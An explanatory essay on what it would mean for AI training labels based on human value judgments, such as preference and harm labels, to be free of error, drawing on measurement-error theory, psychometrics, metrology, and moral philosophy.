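# What "error-free" training data could mean when the labels are human judgments of value

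## How do human judgments become training labels, and what is an error in a label?

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots employ people to judge text. A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better. A harm label records whether a person judged a text harmful or unsafe. Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use those scores to train another model. They use harm labels to train a harm classifier, which flags harmful content, usually so that a chatbot can block or refuse it.

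Labels that record judgments of value can't be checked against a list of correct answers. Yet under some rules such data should be free of errors, and developers routinely clean their labels as if someone knew the correct ones. The theory of measurement error, which was developed for astronomical observations and later adapted by psychologists to tests, at least makes it possible to say what one has to assume before calling such a label wrong.

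### One comparison, from the screen to a reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how researchers at NVIDIA built a dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. A rater sees a user's prompt and two answers from different language models. The guidelines for raters include an example in which the prompt asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets both the date and the city of the final wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should rank the first answer higher, even though it contains more mistakes, because the user wanted to know the winner.

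The rater picks a step on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no midpoint, and writes a sentence or two of justification. A rater can also reject both answers as invalid. Anyone can look up who is right in the football case, but the same guidelines also have to cover pairs where there is nothing to look up. Raters should choose "slightly better" when the differences are minor "or a matter of personal preference", and should slightly prefer the shorter answer when they consider the two tied. A recorded preference for a shorter answer may therefore come from a rater who had no preference.

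Three to five raters judge each pair independently. Suppose four of them give the football pair −3, −3, −2 and +1. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most, average them and round, which yields −3. The label does not record the fourth rater's dissent. If even the three closest scores differ by more than two points, they drop the pair, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. The rule does not distinguish a problem with the question from a mistake by the raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the earlier dataset whose procedure they follow, says the purpose is to avoid training where nobody can confidently estimate the "ground-truth preference", which assumes that there is one.

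The label then reaches the reward model through an assumption that goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model every answer has a reward score, and the log-odds that a person prefers answer A to answer B equal A's score minus B's score. For a prompt x, and in slightly simplified notation, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, write this as

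P(A preferred to B | x) = logistic( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

−log logistic( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ).

Suppose the reward model scores the Spain answer one point above the England answer. A label in favour of Spain then adds 0.31 to the sum, while a label in favour of England adds 1.31 and causes training to move the two scores closer together. A mistaken label enters the formula in the same way as a correct one.

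Wang and colleagues use a version of this loss that also accounts for the strength of the preference. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the earlier HelpSteer2 work used weights of 3, 2 and 1, so a wrong "much better" label has three times the weight of a wrong "slightly better" label. They object that these weights are not based on a model of how people choose between the levels of preference, and they propose learning the boundaries between levels from the data.

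In the last stage, a chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes highly scored answers more likely. This training can change a model a good deal, whatever the labels measure. When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model this way, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

### One verdict of harm, from the screen to a classifier

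*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), also from NVIDIA, gives a comparable account of harm labels. A user might ask how to open a neighbour's front door without the key, and the assistant might decline. A rater reads the whole exchange and marks it as Safe, as Needs Caution, or with one or more risk categories, here perhaps "Criminal Planning/Confessions". At least three raters from a team of twelve judge each item, and they agree about 74% of the time. A majority vote then turns their marks into a single label, safe or unsafe.

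If two of three raters choose the crime category, the exchange is labeled unsafe. If one chooses Safe, one Needs Caution and one the crime category, the label depends on whether the developer counts Needs Caution as safe or unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately left this choice open so that developers could build either a defensive or a permissive system. The same three judgments can therefore produce opposite labels without anyone making a mistake.

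The raters vote on the exchange as a whole, but the classifier has to judge the request and the answer separately, so the labels need a further step. The request takes the label "unsafe". The answer was a refusal, so calling it unsafe would make no sense. For exchanges that the raters voted unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues therefore have three language models judge the answer and use the majority verdict as its label. They then train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the resulting labels. When they instead gave answers the label of the whole exchange, the classifier's F1 score on one test of harmful answers, which combines the share of harmful items found with the share of flags that were right, fell from 0.75 to 0.51.

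Newer pipelines are larger and follow a similar pattern. In *DT-Guard* (2026), a language model relabels public safety data, and items whose new label matches the original go straight into the training set. About 5.5% of the roughly 812,000 final items are labeled "borderline", meaning potentially unsafe or ambiguous. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), a core team of 20 to 30 raters who had all passed a qualifying exam produced what the paper calls "gold-standard labels". An exam can make raters apply a definition of harm in the same way, but neither an exam nor agreement between two sources of labels shows whether the definition captures harm.

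### Observed label, true value and error

To call a label wrong, one needs a target, meaning the thing that the label is supposed to measure and against which it counts as right or wrong. The measurement-error model then consists of one line:

observed label = true value + error.

A label error is the difference between the recorded label and the target. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from surveys. Someone who watched three hours of television a day last week might report two hours when first asked and four when asked again about the same week, because of errors in memory and rounding.

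Random error varies from one labelling to the next and averages out over many labellings. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, which would be outweighed by correct clicks from other raters or from the same rater on other days. Systematic error goes in the same direction each time, so it does not average out. The refusal in the front-door example shows how it arises. If each answer inherits the label of its whole exchange, every refusal of a dangerous request is labelled "unsafe". Adding ten more raters would make the label on the exchange more reliable, but the refusal would still be mislabelled.

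The reliability of a labelling procedure is how far repeated labellings of the same item agree. Suppose that half the items in a dataset are labelled "harmful" 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two independent labellings of an item then agree in 82% of cases. Classical test theory defines reliability as the share of the variance in the labels that comes from stable differences between items, which here is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64. That number depends on the mix of items. If the dataset had only the first kind of item, two labellings would still agree 82% of the time, but the classical reliability would be zero because the items would not differ in how likely they were to be labelled "harmful".

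Wang and colleagues report an agreement coefficient (a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.89, which they attribute partly to removing outlying scores and contested pairs. The figure is accurate for the data they release, but it is a poor guide to how often people agree when they first look at two answers, because they had already removed the scores that agreed least.

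Validity is how far a label measures what the developer wants it to measure. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) defines a psychological test as valid for measuring an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. Raters who always choose the longer of two answers are perfectly reliable, but their labels are invalid as measurements of helpfulness, or valid only to the extent that longer answers are more helpful.

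In a less artificial case, the programming part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues asked raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these labels picked the right solution in just 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers hypothesize that the score was low because JudgeBench counts only correctness. If so, the raters followed their instructions, and the labels are a decent measure of whether an engineer would like to read the code but a weak measure of whether it works. Whether the labels are valid depends on which of these they are meant to measure.

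### Two kinds of true score

The idea of a "true" judgment of quality is older than machine learning. In *Measuring the Mind*, Borsboom traces it to an 1888 lecture in which the economist Francis Edgeworth applied the astronomers' theory of errors to the marking of student essays. Edgeworth proposed to treat "the mean judgment of competent critics as the true judgment" and each critic's deviation from it as an error, so one of the first things measured in this way was a matter of evaluation.

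Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave the idea its standard form in 1968. They define a person's true score t as the expected value of the observed score X over repetitions of the same test, and the error as whatever remains:

t = E(X), error = X − t.

Actually repeating a question many times would not work, because people remember their previous answers, learn and get tired. Lord and Novick borrow a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which an interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, then washes his brain and asks again, many times. The proportion of favourable answers is his true score. Similarly, if a rater judged the same text a hundred times with no memory of the earlier rounds and said "harmful" eighty times, the classical true score would be 0.8.

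In Lord and Novick's theory, errors cancel by definition. Astronomers who average many sightings of a planet have to assume that errors cancel, and the assumption can fail, for instance if the telescope is bent. Under Lord and Novick's definition, a rater who always prefers the longer answer has a true score that always favours the longer answer, and so makes no errors. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that if one equates the attribute with the true score, every conceivable test is valid, though only for its own true score. Applied to labels, this would make a dataset trivially correct on average about whatever its raters tend to say.

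Most people who speak of a wrong label have something else in mind, namely a truth about the text or the pair of answers that holds whatever the raters say. Psychometricians call this a Platonic true score. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, use the Platonic notion when they describe a mistaken preference label as one where the rejected answer is "genuinely preferable". The two notions fit together in one equation:

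label − Platonic truth = (label − classical true score) + (classical true score − Platonic truth).

Suppose a text really is harmful, so its Platonic value is 1, and a rater whose classical true score for it is 0.8 records 0 on this occasion. The total error is −1. The random error is −0.8, which would average out over repeated labels, and the systematic error is −0.2, which would remain. Repeated labelling therefore gives information only about the random error, and measuring the systematic error requires some other way of finding the truth.

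Yeh and Li's own experiments show that developers use a model's output as that other route, letting it stand in for what is genuinely preferable. The experiments compare 13 methods of cleaning preference data. Some discard or reverse a label when a language model scores the rejected answer higher, others when a committee of six reward models votes against the label, and others when a reward model trained on the same data gives the chosen answer too small a lead.

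If the labels that such a method picks out were simply backwards, reversing them should help at least as much as discarding them. With the majority vote of the six reward models, discarding gave better results than reversing on all four datasets, and on three of the four, reversing was worse than leaving the labels alone. These results were measured with a different reward model, so they are weak evidence about whether any single label is correct. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a known share of a dataset's labels point the wrong way and the rest are right. Many of the suspect labels may have been close calls, where neither direction was a mistake.

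### Why yes-or-no labels need misclassification rates

The equation "observed = true + error" suits quantities such as hours of television, where an error can go either way whatever the true value is. It is less suited to a label that can only be 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful). If the true value is 1, the error can only be 0 or −1, and if the true value is 0, the error can only be 0 or +1. The error therefore depends on the true value, and a model that treats the two as independent is wrong.

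The remedy is to describe the errors separately for each true value, with two misclassification rates. Let a be the chance that a truly harmless item gets the label "harmful", and b the chance that a truly harmful item gets the label "harmless". The average error is then a for harmless items and −b for harmful ones. With p for the share of harmful items, the covariance between truth and error comes to

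−(a + b) × p × (1 − p),

which is zero only if raters make no errors or if all the items are of one kind.

Psychometricians debated this point in the late 1960s, when Klein and Cleary pointed out the problems that Platonic true scores cause for classical theory and Levy disputed their case. Joreskog, Linn and Werts (1971), in *A Congeneric Model for Platonic True Scores*, answered with a model for two-valued items in which true scores also take only two values but do not correlate with the errors. If those values were 0 and 1, zero correlation and zero average error would force every label to be correct. If both classes contain errors, the values must lie strictly between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, they are a for harmless items and 1 − b for harmful ones. These values are classical true scores, one for each class, and only the class itself is Platonic.

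Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.2. Raters then flag 80 of the harmful texts and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. So 36% of the 125 texts labeled "harmful" are harmless, even though raters misjudge only 5% of harmless texts.

Medical statisticians usually state the same rates as sensitivity (1 − b) and specificity (1 − a), and in 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate them for each rater from overlapping labels alone. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) extends their approach and has to resolve an ambiguity in it. The 125 flags in the example would also arise if 900 of the texts were harmful and the raters got nearly everything backwards, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.95. Adding more raters of the same sort does not help, because every rater could be reversed in the same way. The paper therefore adds a constraint that rules out raters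 who do worse than chance. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Here identification depends partly on an assumption about how the raters' labels relate to the truth.

A single number, the flip rate, is often enough to describe the error in a preference label, because it is usually arbitrary which answer comes first on the screen. The flip rate is the chance that the label records the opposite of the target, so it depends on what the target is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two answers differ by one point of reward, 27% of labels favour the answer with the lower score, even when people behave exactly as the model assumes. If the target is the answer with the higher score, the flip rate for this pair is 27%. But if the target is how often people choose each answer, the labels should include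 that 27%, and removing them would introduce an error.

### Items, raters and moments

A misclassification rate is silent about where the mistakes come from. Chew and colleagues start from the classical model and move the true value from the person who answers to the item that someone labels. With i for the rater, j for the item and t for the occasion,

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ.

Here Y is the observed label, μⱼ the true label of the item, and ε the error. They then split the error into three parts:

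εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

The term βⱼ is the difficulty of the item. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" will mislead even careful raters, because grammatically "that can talk" could describe the cage. The term ρᵢ is a stable tendency of the rater. In one of their examples, a rater who lacks medical knowledge rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures both times they are asked. The term σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise, as when a rater correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, but rejects it later when more tired.

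Whole groups of raters can share a stable tendency. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from one vendor mostly chose the firm rating "better" for one response or the other, while ratings from a second vendor clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, although easier prompts might also explain the difference.

A sum of this kind cannot itself be a "yes" or a "no". Chew and colleagues therefore treat it as a hidden propensity to give the correct label and convert it into a probability:

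P(correct) = Φ( μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ ),

where Φ is a function such as the logistic one above. Suppose that a good rater on an easy item has a propensity of 2, which means 88% correct. A hard item that subtracts 1.5 brings this down to 62%. A weak rater who subtracts 1 gets 73% on the easy item and 38% on the hard one. The same weakness costs 15 percentage points in the one case and 24 in the other, so a rater's error rate on easy test questions is a poor forecast of the rate on contested material.

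The scheme helps in deciding what to repair, since a hard item may need a clearer question, a weak rater more training, and a momentary slip only a second look. But the formula implies a limit. Averaging an item's labels over a great many raters and occasions removes the slips, and also removes individual tendencies if they point in different directions. What remains is μⱼ + βⱼ, the truth plus whatever misleads everyone, and more labels cannot separate the two without outside information. The version for yes-or-no labels has a similar problem, because its outcome is whether a label was correct, and someone has to supply the correct label first. In their own application, Chew and colleagues infer the correct label from the raters' consensus, so a lone rater who notices what the others have missed is counted as wrong.

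### When each rater has an own truth

Everything so far has assumed one true label per item. For offensiveness or toxicity Chew and colleagues consider this doubtful, and they extend the model so that each rater can have an own true label:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ.

Now μⱼ is the population's shared reading of item j, and δᵢⱼ is the stable difference between rater i's reading and that shared one. The observed label is Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f( μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ ), where f is the process that turns these terms into a category. A label is an error if it departs from what the rater, on their own view, would call correct.

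*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) had drawn a similar line, defining label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true internal judgment. It also distinguishes an objective model, in which labels are noisy judgments, from a subjective one, in which every label is a valid judgment and the spread of labels reflects real differences between people. The extension by Chew and colleagues lies between the two, since raters may differ without anyone being wrong but may also misread, tire or click the wrong button.

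Two of their invented examples show why the added term matters. In the first, two raters each judge twice whether the remark "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times and the other says no both times. They have different thresholds and each is content with their own answers, so none of their labels is an error. In the second, the raters judge "Whatever you say, boss", and again one says yes twice and the other says no twice. This time both believe that sarcasm is offensive, but the second rater tends to miss it, so both of that rater's labels are errors by the rater's own standard.

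The recorded labels are identical in the two cases, but the cases differ in whether the second rater would stand by the answer after looking again. Chew and colleagues rely on this kind of self-check when they use real data to test whether raters share one truth.

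## What could the correct label be when the label is a value judgment?

Some readers would find the comment "Wow, they are such a great community" offensive and others would not. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate two sources of disagreement. The comment is ambiguous, because a reader who lacks the context cannot tell whether the writer means it. It is also what the paper calls polyphonic, because even readers who agree that it is sarcastic may differ over how bad the sarcasm is. "I hate boomers" is only polyphonic, because its meaning is clear but people differ over whether boomers can be a target of hate speech.

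Context can remove the ambiguity. Suppose raters see the comment under a news report about a crime and know that "they" refers to an immigrant group, which is enough to recognise the sarcasm. Of 100 raters, 70 call the comment offensive and 30, including Dana, do not. Whether Dana's label is an error depends on the target it is meant to match, which could be her own settled judgment, the view of a named population, the result of applying a written rule, or what is in fact right. Some philosophers equate what is in fact right with what an ideally informed judge would say.

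### The rater's own settled judgment

If the target is what Dana herself thinks, her label is wrong only if she would take it back on reflection, for example because she clicked the wrong button or missed the sarcasm despite the context. If she saw the sarcasm and considers it harmless, her label is correct even though 70 people disagree with her.

Chew and colleagues adopt this target when they give each rater their own true label. It also fits the approach that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call descriptive labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Developers using this approach encourage raters to give their own opinions and treat the resulting dataset as a detailed survey of beliefs.

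Error-free labels of this kind can exist, since Dana only has to look again carefully and confirm her answer. But half the labels in an error-free dataset could then contradict the other half, and a developer would still not know whether to block the comment.

A label can also be wrong even if it agrees with the majority. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers who try to guess what the client wants because they fear they won't be paid. If Dana marks the comment "offensive" for that reason, she agrees with the 70, but her label is wrong because it does not express her view.

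Dana may not have a settled judgment. If every further look or argument changes her mind, her label has nothing to match until someone decides how much reflection is enough, whether that is a second glance, an hour's thought, or a conversation with a member of the group in question. The more reflection they require, the closer this target comes to the verdict of an ideally informed judge.

### The view of a named population

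If Dana's label is instead treated as one response in a survey, her "not offensive" is no more an error than a vote for a losing candidate. The dataset contains an error only if it misstates how people judge the comment, for instance by giving the share who find it offensive as 50% when it is 70%, or by giving the majority view as "not offensive".

This target requires a named population, because different populations give different answers. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at women journalists. They also cite a study of eight countries in which views on how harmful sexually explicit language is varied strongly by country, although people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. Munir and colleagues cite a system that predicts how a "jury" with chosen demographics would judge a text. Changing the jury's make-up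 changed 14% of the verdicts on toxicity.

It isn't always obvious which division of the population matters. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults and found that the social or political identities that divide viewers vary from image to image. A dataset with the right proportion of each political party may still misrepresent opinion on an image that divides people by sex or age.

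A correct majority label exists unless the population is evenly split, but a small panel will often miss it. If 70% of the population find a comment offensive and a developer picks three raters at random, most of the panel will say "not offensive" 22% of the time, even though no rater has made a mistake. With five raters, this happens 16% of the time. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single text takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. One toxicity study they cite recruited 641 people but had them judge only 15 texts.

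### A true score of 0.7

The classical true score, which is the expected value of the label, leads to an odd result for such items. If a developer picks a rater at random from the population, the label will be 1 ("offensive") with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so the true score is 0.7. The error in the label is therefore either

1 − 0.7 = +0.3, or 0 − 0.7 = −0.7.

Raters can only answer yes or no, so every label of this comment contains error, however honest and attentive the rater is. The errors average out to zero, since 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A yes-or-no label can be error-free in this sense only if the true score is exactly 0 or 1, meaning everyone would always give the same label. Requiring error-free labels would therefore mean allowing no contested items in the data.

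The argument also applies to a single rater who would call the comment offensive seven times out of ten if she could not remember her earlier answers. Dana, by contrast, would say "not offensive" every time, so her own true score is 0 and her label matches it exactly. Her label contains error only if we read it as the whole population's label for the comment.

The obvious reply is to record 0.7. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, urges developers to publish every rater's label and to test models against the whole distribution of human judgments. Training on distributions isn't difficult either. Sirotkina notes that replacing the single correct answer with the observed distribution of answers takes one line of code. If q is the share of raters who say "offensive" and s is the probability that the model predicts, the usual loss becomes

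−[ q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s) ],

which is smallest when s = q. For preference labels under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.85 between the two reward scores.

Ten labels, seven of them 1 and three of them 0, lead to the same minimum. A model can therefore still learn the right share from labels that all contain error, as long as nobody reduces them to a majority vote first. With a large enough panel, the majority vote replaces 0.7 with 1 every time, which turns a random error into a systematic error of +0.3.

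Recording a share answers the argument, but the recorded share is only an estimate. If the true share is 0.7, a sample of ten raters will give exactly 0.7 only 27% of the time. The standard error is about 0.14 with ten raters and 0.05 with a hundred. A developer can make the error as small as the budget allows and say roughly how large it is, but that is a different standard from having no error.

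The reply also assumes that the population's view is the right target. Someone who thinks the 30 have missed what is wrong with the comment will not accept 0.7 as its true value. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for handling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) distinguish statistical models that assume one hidden true label per item from models that predict a distribution of labels. Suppose seven of ten raters call the comment offensive. If a model of the first type starts with both labels equally likely and assumes each rater is right 70% of the time, it puts the probability that the comment is truly offensive at 97%. A model of the second type estimates that about 70% of people find it offensive. If a thousand more raters split the same way, the first estimate approaches certainty while the second stays at about 70%.

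### Definitional uncertainty

Another possibility is that "offensive" is too loosely defined for the comment to have one correct label. The third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard reference for metrologists, who study measurement, defines a true value as one "consistent with the definition of a quantity" (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology). It explains that, because definitions are never complete, there is a set of such values rather than just one.

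For example, people are about a centimetre taller in the morning than in the evening, so if the definition of "height" does not mention the time of day, a range of values is consistent with it, and measuring with a laser would not narrow that range. JCGM calls the resulting uncertainty "definitional uncertainty" and describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. When it is negligible compared with the other uncertainties, one may treat the true value as "essentially unique".

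If a developer asks only whether the comment is "offensive", without saying to whom, how strongly, or whether intention matters, both answers may be consistent with the question. In that case neither Dana nor the 70 have made an error, and more careful raters would not help. The set of true values contains both 0 and 1, which is different from saying that the true score is 0.7. A survey of raters would only show how people tend to complete the definition.

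The remedy is a more detailed definition, but a new definition changes what the labels measure. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a project that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers merged the types into five and trained a new classifier, accuracy rose to 92%. Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody can say which set of labels is "right" without knowing what the classifier is for.

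Definitional uncertainty applies to labels only by analogy. JCGM defines it for quantities, but categories such as the colour of a paint sample have no magnitude, and JCGM calls them nominal properties. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, note that the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* does not define uncertainty for such properties. Its draft fourth edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) adds a chapter on nominal properties that includes the term "examination uncertainty". IUPAC, the international union of chemists, already defines this term as the fraction of results that differ from a reference value. A laboratory that identifies virus variants can compare its results with a reference library, but for a sarcastic comment, someone would first have to decide what the reference is.

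The analogy is closer if people can rank comments from less to more offensive. The fourth edition counts properties that can be ranked this way as quantities, even if the distances between ranks mean nothing. The definition then leaves open where on the scale "offensive" begins. The fourth edition also defines measurement error relative to a reference value, and the true value is only one kind of reference. That suits labels well, because we can speak of error without first settling whether there is a single truth about offensiveness.

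### The verdict of a written rule

Röttger and colleagues contrast labelling by opinion with what they call prescriptive labelling, in which raters set their own views aside and apply a written rule. If the rule counts sarcastic praise of an ethnic group as offensive, Dana's label is an error whatever she thinks of the comment. Companies that moderate content need such labels because they want their classifiers to enforce one policy. Facebook's policy for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, was 300 pages long. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they see an advantage in written rules because outsiders can read and challenge them.

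They also compared the two in an experiment. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave all three the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the guideline group, but with only a short definition of hate speech. Fleiss' kappa, reported in the results below, measures agreement corrected for chance.

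| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 74% is roughly what would result if three of the 20 raters dissented on every post, and 94% if there were a single dissenter on about six posts in ten and none on the rest. The short definition made no difference. Raters who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their opinions, probably because they had fallen back on their own views.

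The experiment shows that detailed rules can make labels much more reliable, at least for these posts and guidelines, but not that the labels became more valid.

An error-free label can exist under this target wherever the rule yields exactly one verdict. Röttger and colleagues concede that no rulebook covers every case and that raters fill the gaps with their own judgment. Rules can also yield more than one verdict. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which experts sort sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit they advertise, such as efficiency or safety, with each sentence meant to belong to one category. The experts wrote nine yes-or-no criteria, three for each category, and several raters applied them. Nearly half of the sentences that met any criterion met criteria from more than one category. That share depends on how many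 raters have to agree that a criterion applies, but a rate near one half suggests a fault in the scheme more than carelessness. Rair and colleagues recommend testing the rules this way before finalizing the labels.

Even when the rule is clear, it can be hard to check a label against it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters rarely record which guideline they relied on. If Dana doesn't cite a guideline for her "not offensive" label, a reviewer cannot tell whether she misread the rule on sarcasm, overlooked it, or applied a different rule that also covers the comment.

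Developers therefore often add an adjudication protocol, a stated procedure for deciding disputed labels. The correct label could then be either the one the rule requires or the one the adjudicator chooses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed the same problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a scorer in a game. The scorer's decision is final, but it can still be wrong, because the players are playing by the scoring rule. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, they would be playing a different game. Every adjudicated dataset is error-free by definition if the adjudicator's decision makes a label correct, but if the rule makes it correct, adjudicators can make mistakes and someone has to check their work.

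Munir and colleagues have a more fundamental objection. Using a distinction from Indian thought, they accuse developers of caring only about *niti* (justice as correct procedure) and not *nyaya* (justice as the removal of actual injustice). A label may follow the rule exactly even though the rule is unfair to the people it concerns. But judging a rule unfair requires a standard other than the rule.

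### What is in fact right

Högberg and colleagues argue that every "ground truth", the machine-learning term for labels treated as correct, is a human construction that could have turned out differently. One of their examples is a popular dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Its labels come from a field guide, except that mushrooms of unknown edibility were labeled poisonous, and users can no longer tell which ones. Although human decisions shaped these labels, a label can still be wrong, because a mushroom is either safe to eat or not. It is less clear that a comparable fact determines whether the label "offensive" is correct.

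A survey can establish whether the comment upsets members of the group, which is the factual part of the question. Whether they have good reason to be upset is a value judgment, and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes such a judgment correct.

Moral realists think that a value judgment is correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone believes, so a label chosen by 70 of 100 raters could be wrong, and so could one chosen by all 100. On this view an error-free label exists for every item, except perhaps for borderline cases where the word used as the label is vague. But no number of labels could prove that a dataset is free of errors, since all the raters might share a prejudice.

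In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth argued that whether a value judgment is correct depends on how an imaginary "ideal observer" would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Dana's label is an error if the observer would disapprove of the comment. Firth's theory suggests how to improve labels, since developers can give raters more information and exclude those with a stake in the matter. But there is a single correct label only if all ideal observers would react the same way. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that they might not, since two people could know all the facts and still have different feelings about them.

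David Lewis allowed for this in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). Roughly, he thought something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as we could. If people would still differ after that, there may be no such thing as value in general, only value for one population or another. The correct label would then depend on what members of a particular population would say if fully informed. The share of them giving a particular answer might again be 0.7, although no survey could measure it directly.

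Relativists such as Gilbert Harman hold that moral judgments are correct only relative to a moral framework. For them, the label "offensive" is incomplete until someone specifies whose standards apply. Dana's label can then be straightforwardly wrong, but the target has become either a population's view or a code of rules.

According to expressivists, a person who calls the comment offensive is expressing disapproval rather than describing a fact. It seems that a label could then be wrong only if the annotator made a slip or was insincere. Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, wanted to preserve ordinary talk of moral mistakes. On his account, when Dana wonders whether she is wrong, she is wondering whether she would change her mind if she were better informed, more sympathetic or more mature. An error-free label would be one that the annotator would still give after all such improvements.

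Andy Egan raised a problem for this account in "Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error" (2007). Suppose Dana's verdict would survive every change she would regard as an improvement. The 70 can still think she is wrong, because they have their own standards of improvement. But if being wrong means that her view would not survive improvement, Dana can't think that one of her own views might survive every improvement and still be wrong. She would know in advance that she can't make the deepest kind of moral error, but that everyone else could. Blackburn replied in 2009 that his account does not commit anyone to such a guarantee. Whether or not his reply succeeds, a company that counts a label as an error only when the company itself would revise it has the problem Egan describes, because it can find deep mistakes in everyone's judgments except its own.

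For developers, the most important difference between these positions is whether the 70 could be wrong about the comment while accurately reporting what they think. Realists, Firth and Blackburn can all say that this is possible. A relativist who equates a group's standards with whatever most of its members believe cannot say so if the 70 represent the group.

### Disagreement as information

Perspectivists want to preserve disagreement in the data. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists consult many raters but may still reduce their labels to one for each item, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train or test a model. Basile and colleagues argue that some things do not fit into a single category, that disagreement helps to identify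 borderline cases, and that a majority vote makes the opinion of the larger group look like an objective fact. They admit that their approach is expensive, because it requires many raters, and that a model is harder to test without a single correct answer to compare its output with.

Plank prefers the term "human label variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that different answers cannot all be right. She accepts that a single correct label makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but thinks it often does not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

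Munir and colleagues go further, calling it a fallacy to treat raters as "noisy sensors" whose biases developers should clean away, and arguing that majority voting silences minorities. Their review shows that this criticism is common in the research literature. It is weaker evidence of how often disagreement reflects a minority's perspective, because they interpreted themes in the papers and did not pool measurements. Some of the papers were also likely to share their outlook, since the terms that qualified a paper for screening included "epistemic justice" and variants of "perspectivism".

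Their argument also combines the claim that several answers can be equally valid with the claim that people with direct experience notice things other raters miss. These claims do not fit together easily. For example, they report that language models consistently underestimate subtle hostility towards disabled people which members of that community recognise. But a model can underestimate hostility only if there is a correct estimate. If members of the immigrant group see something in the sarcastic comment that Dana has missed, she may be wrong. Recording her label as one perspective among several would then understate what the group's members know.

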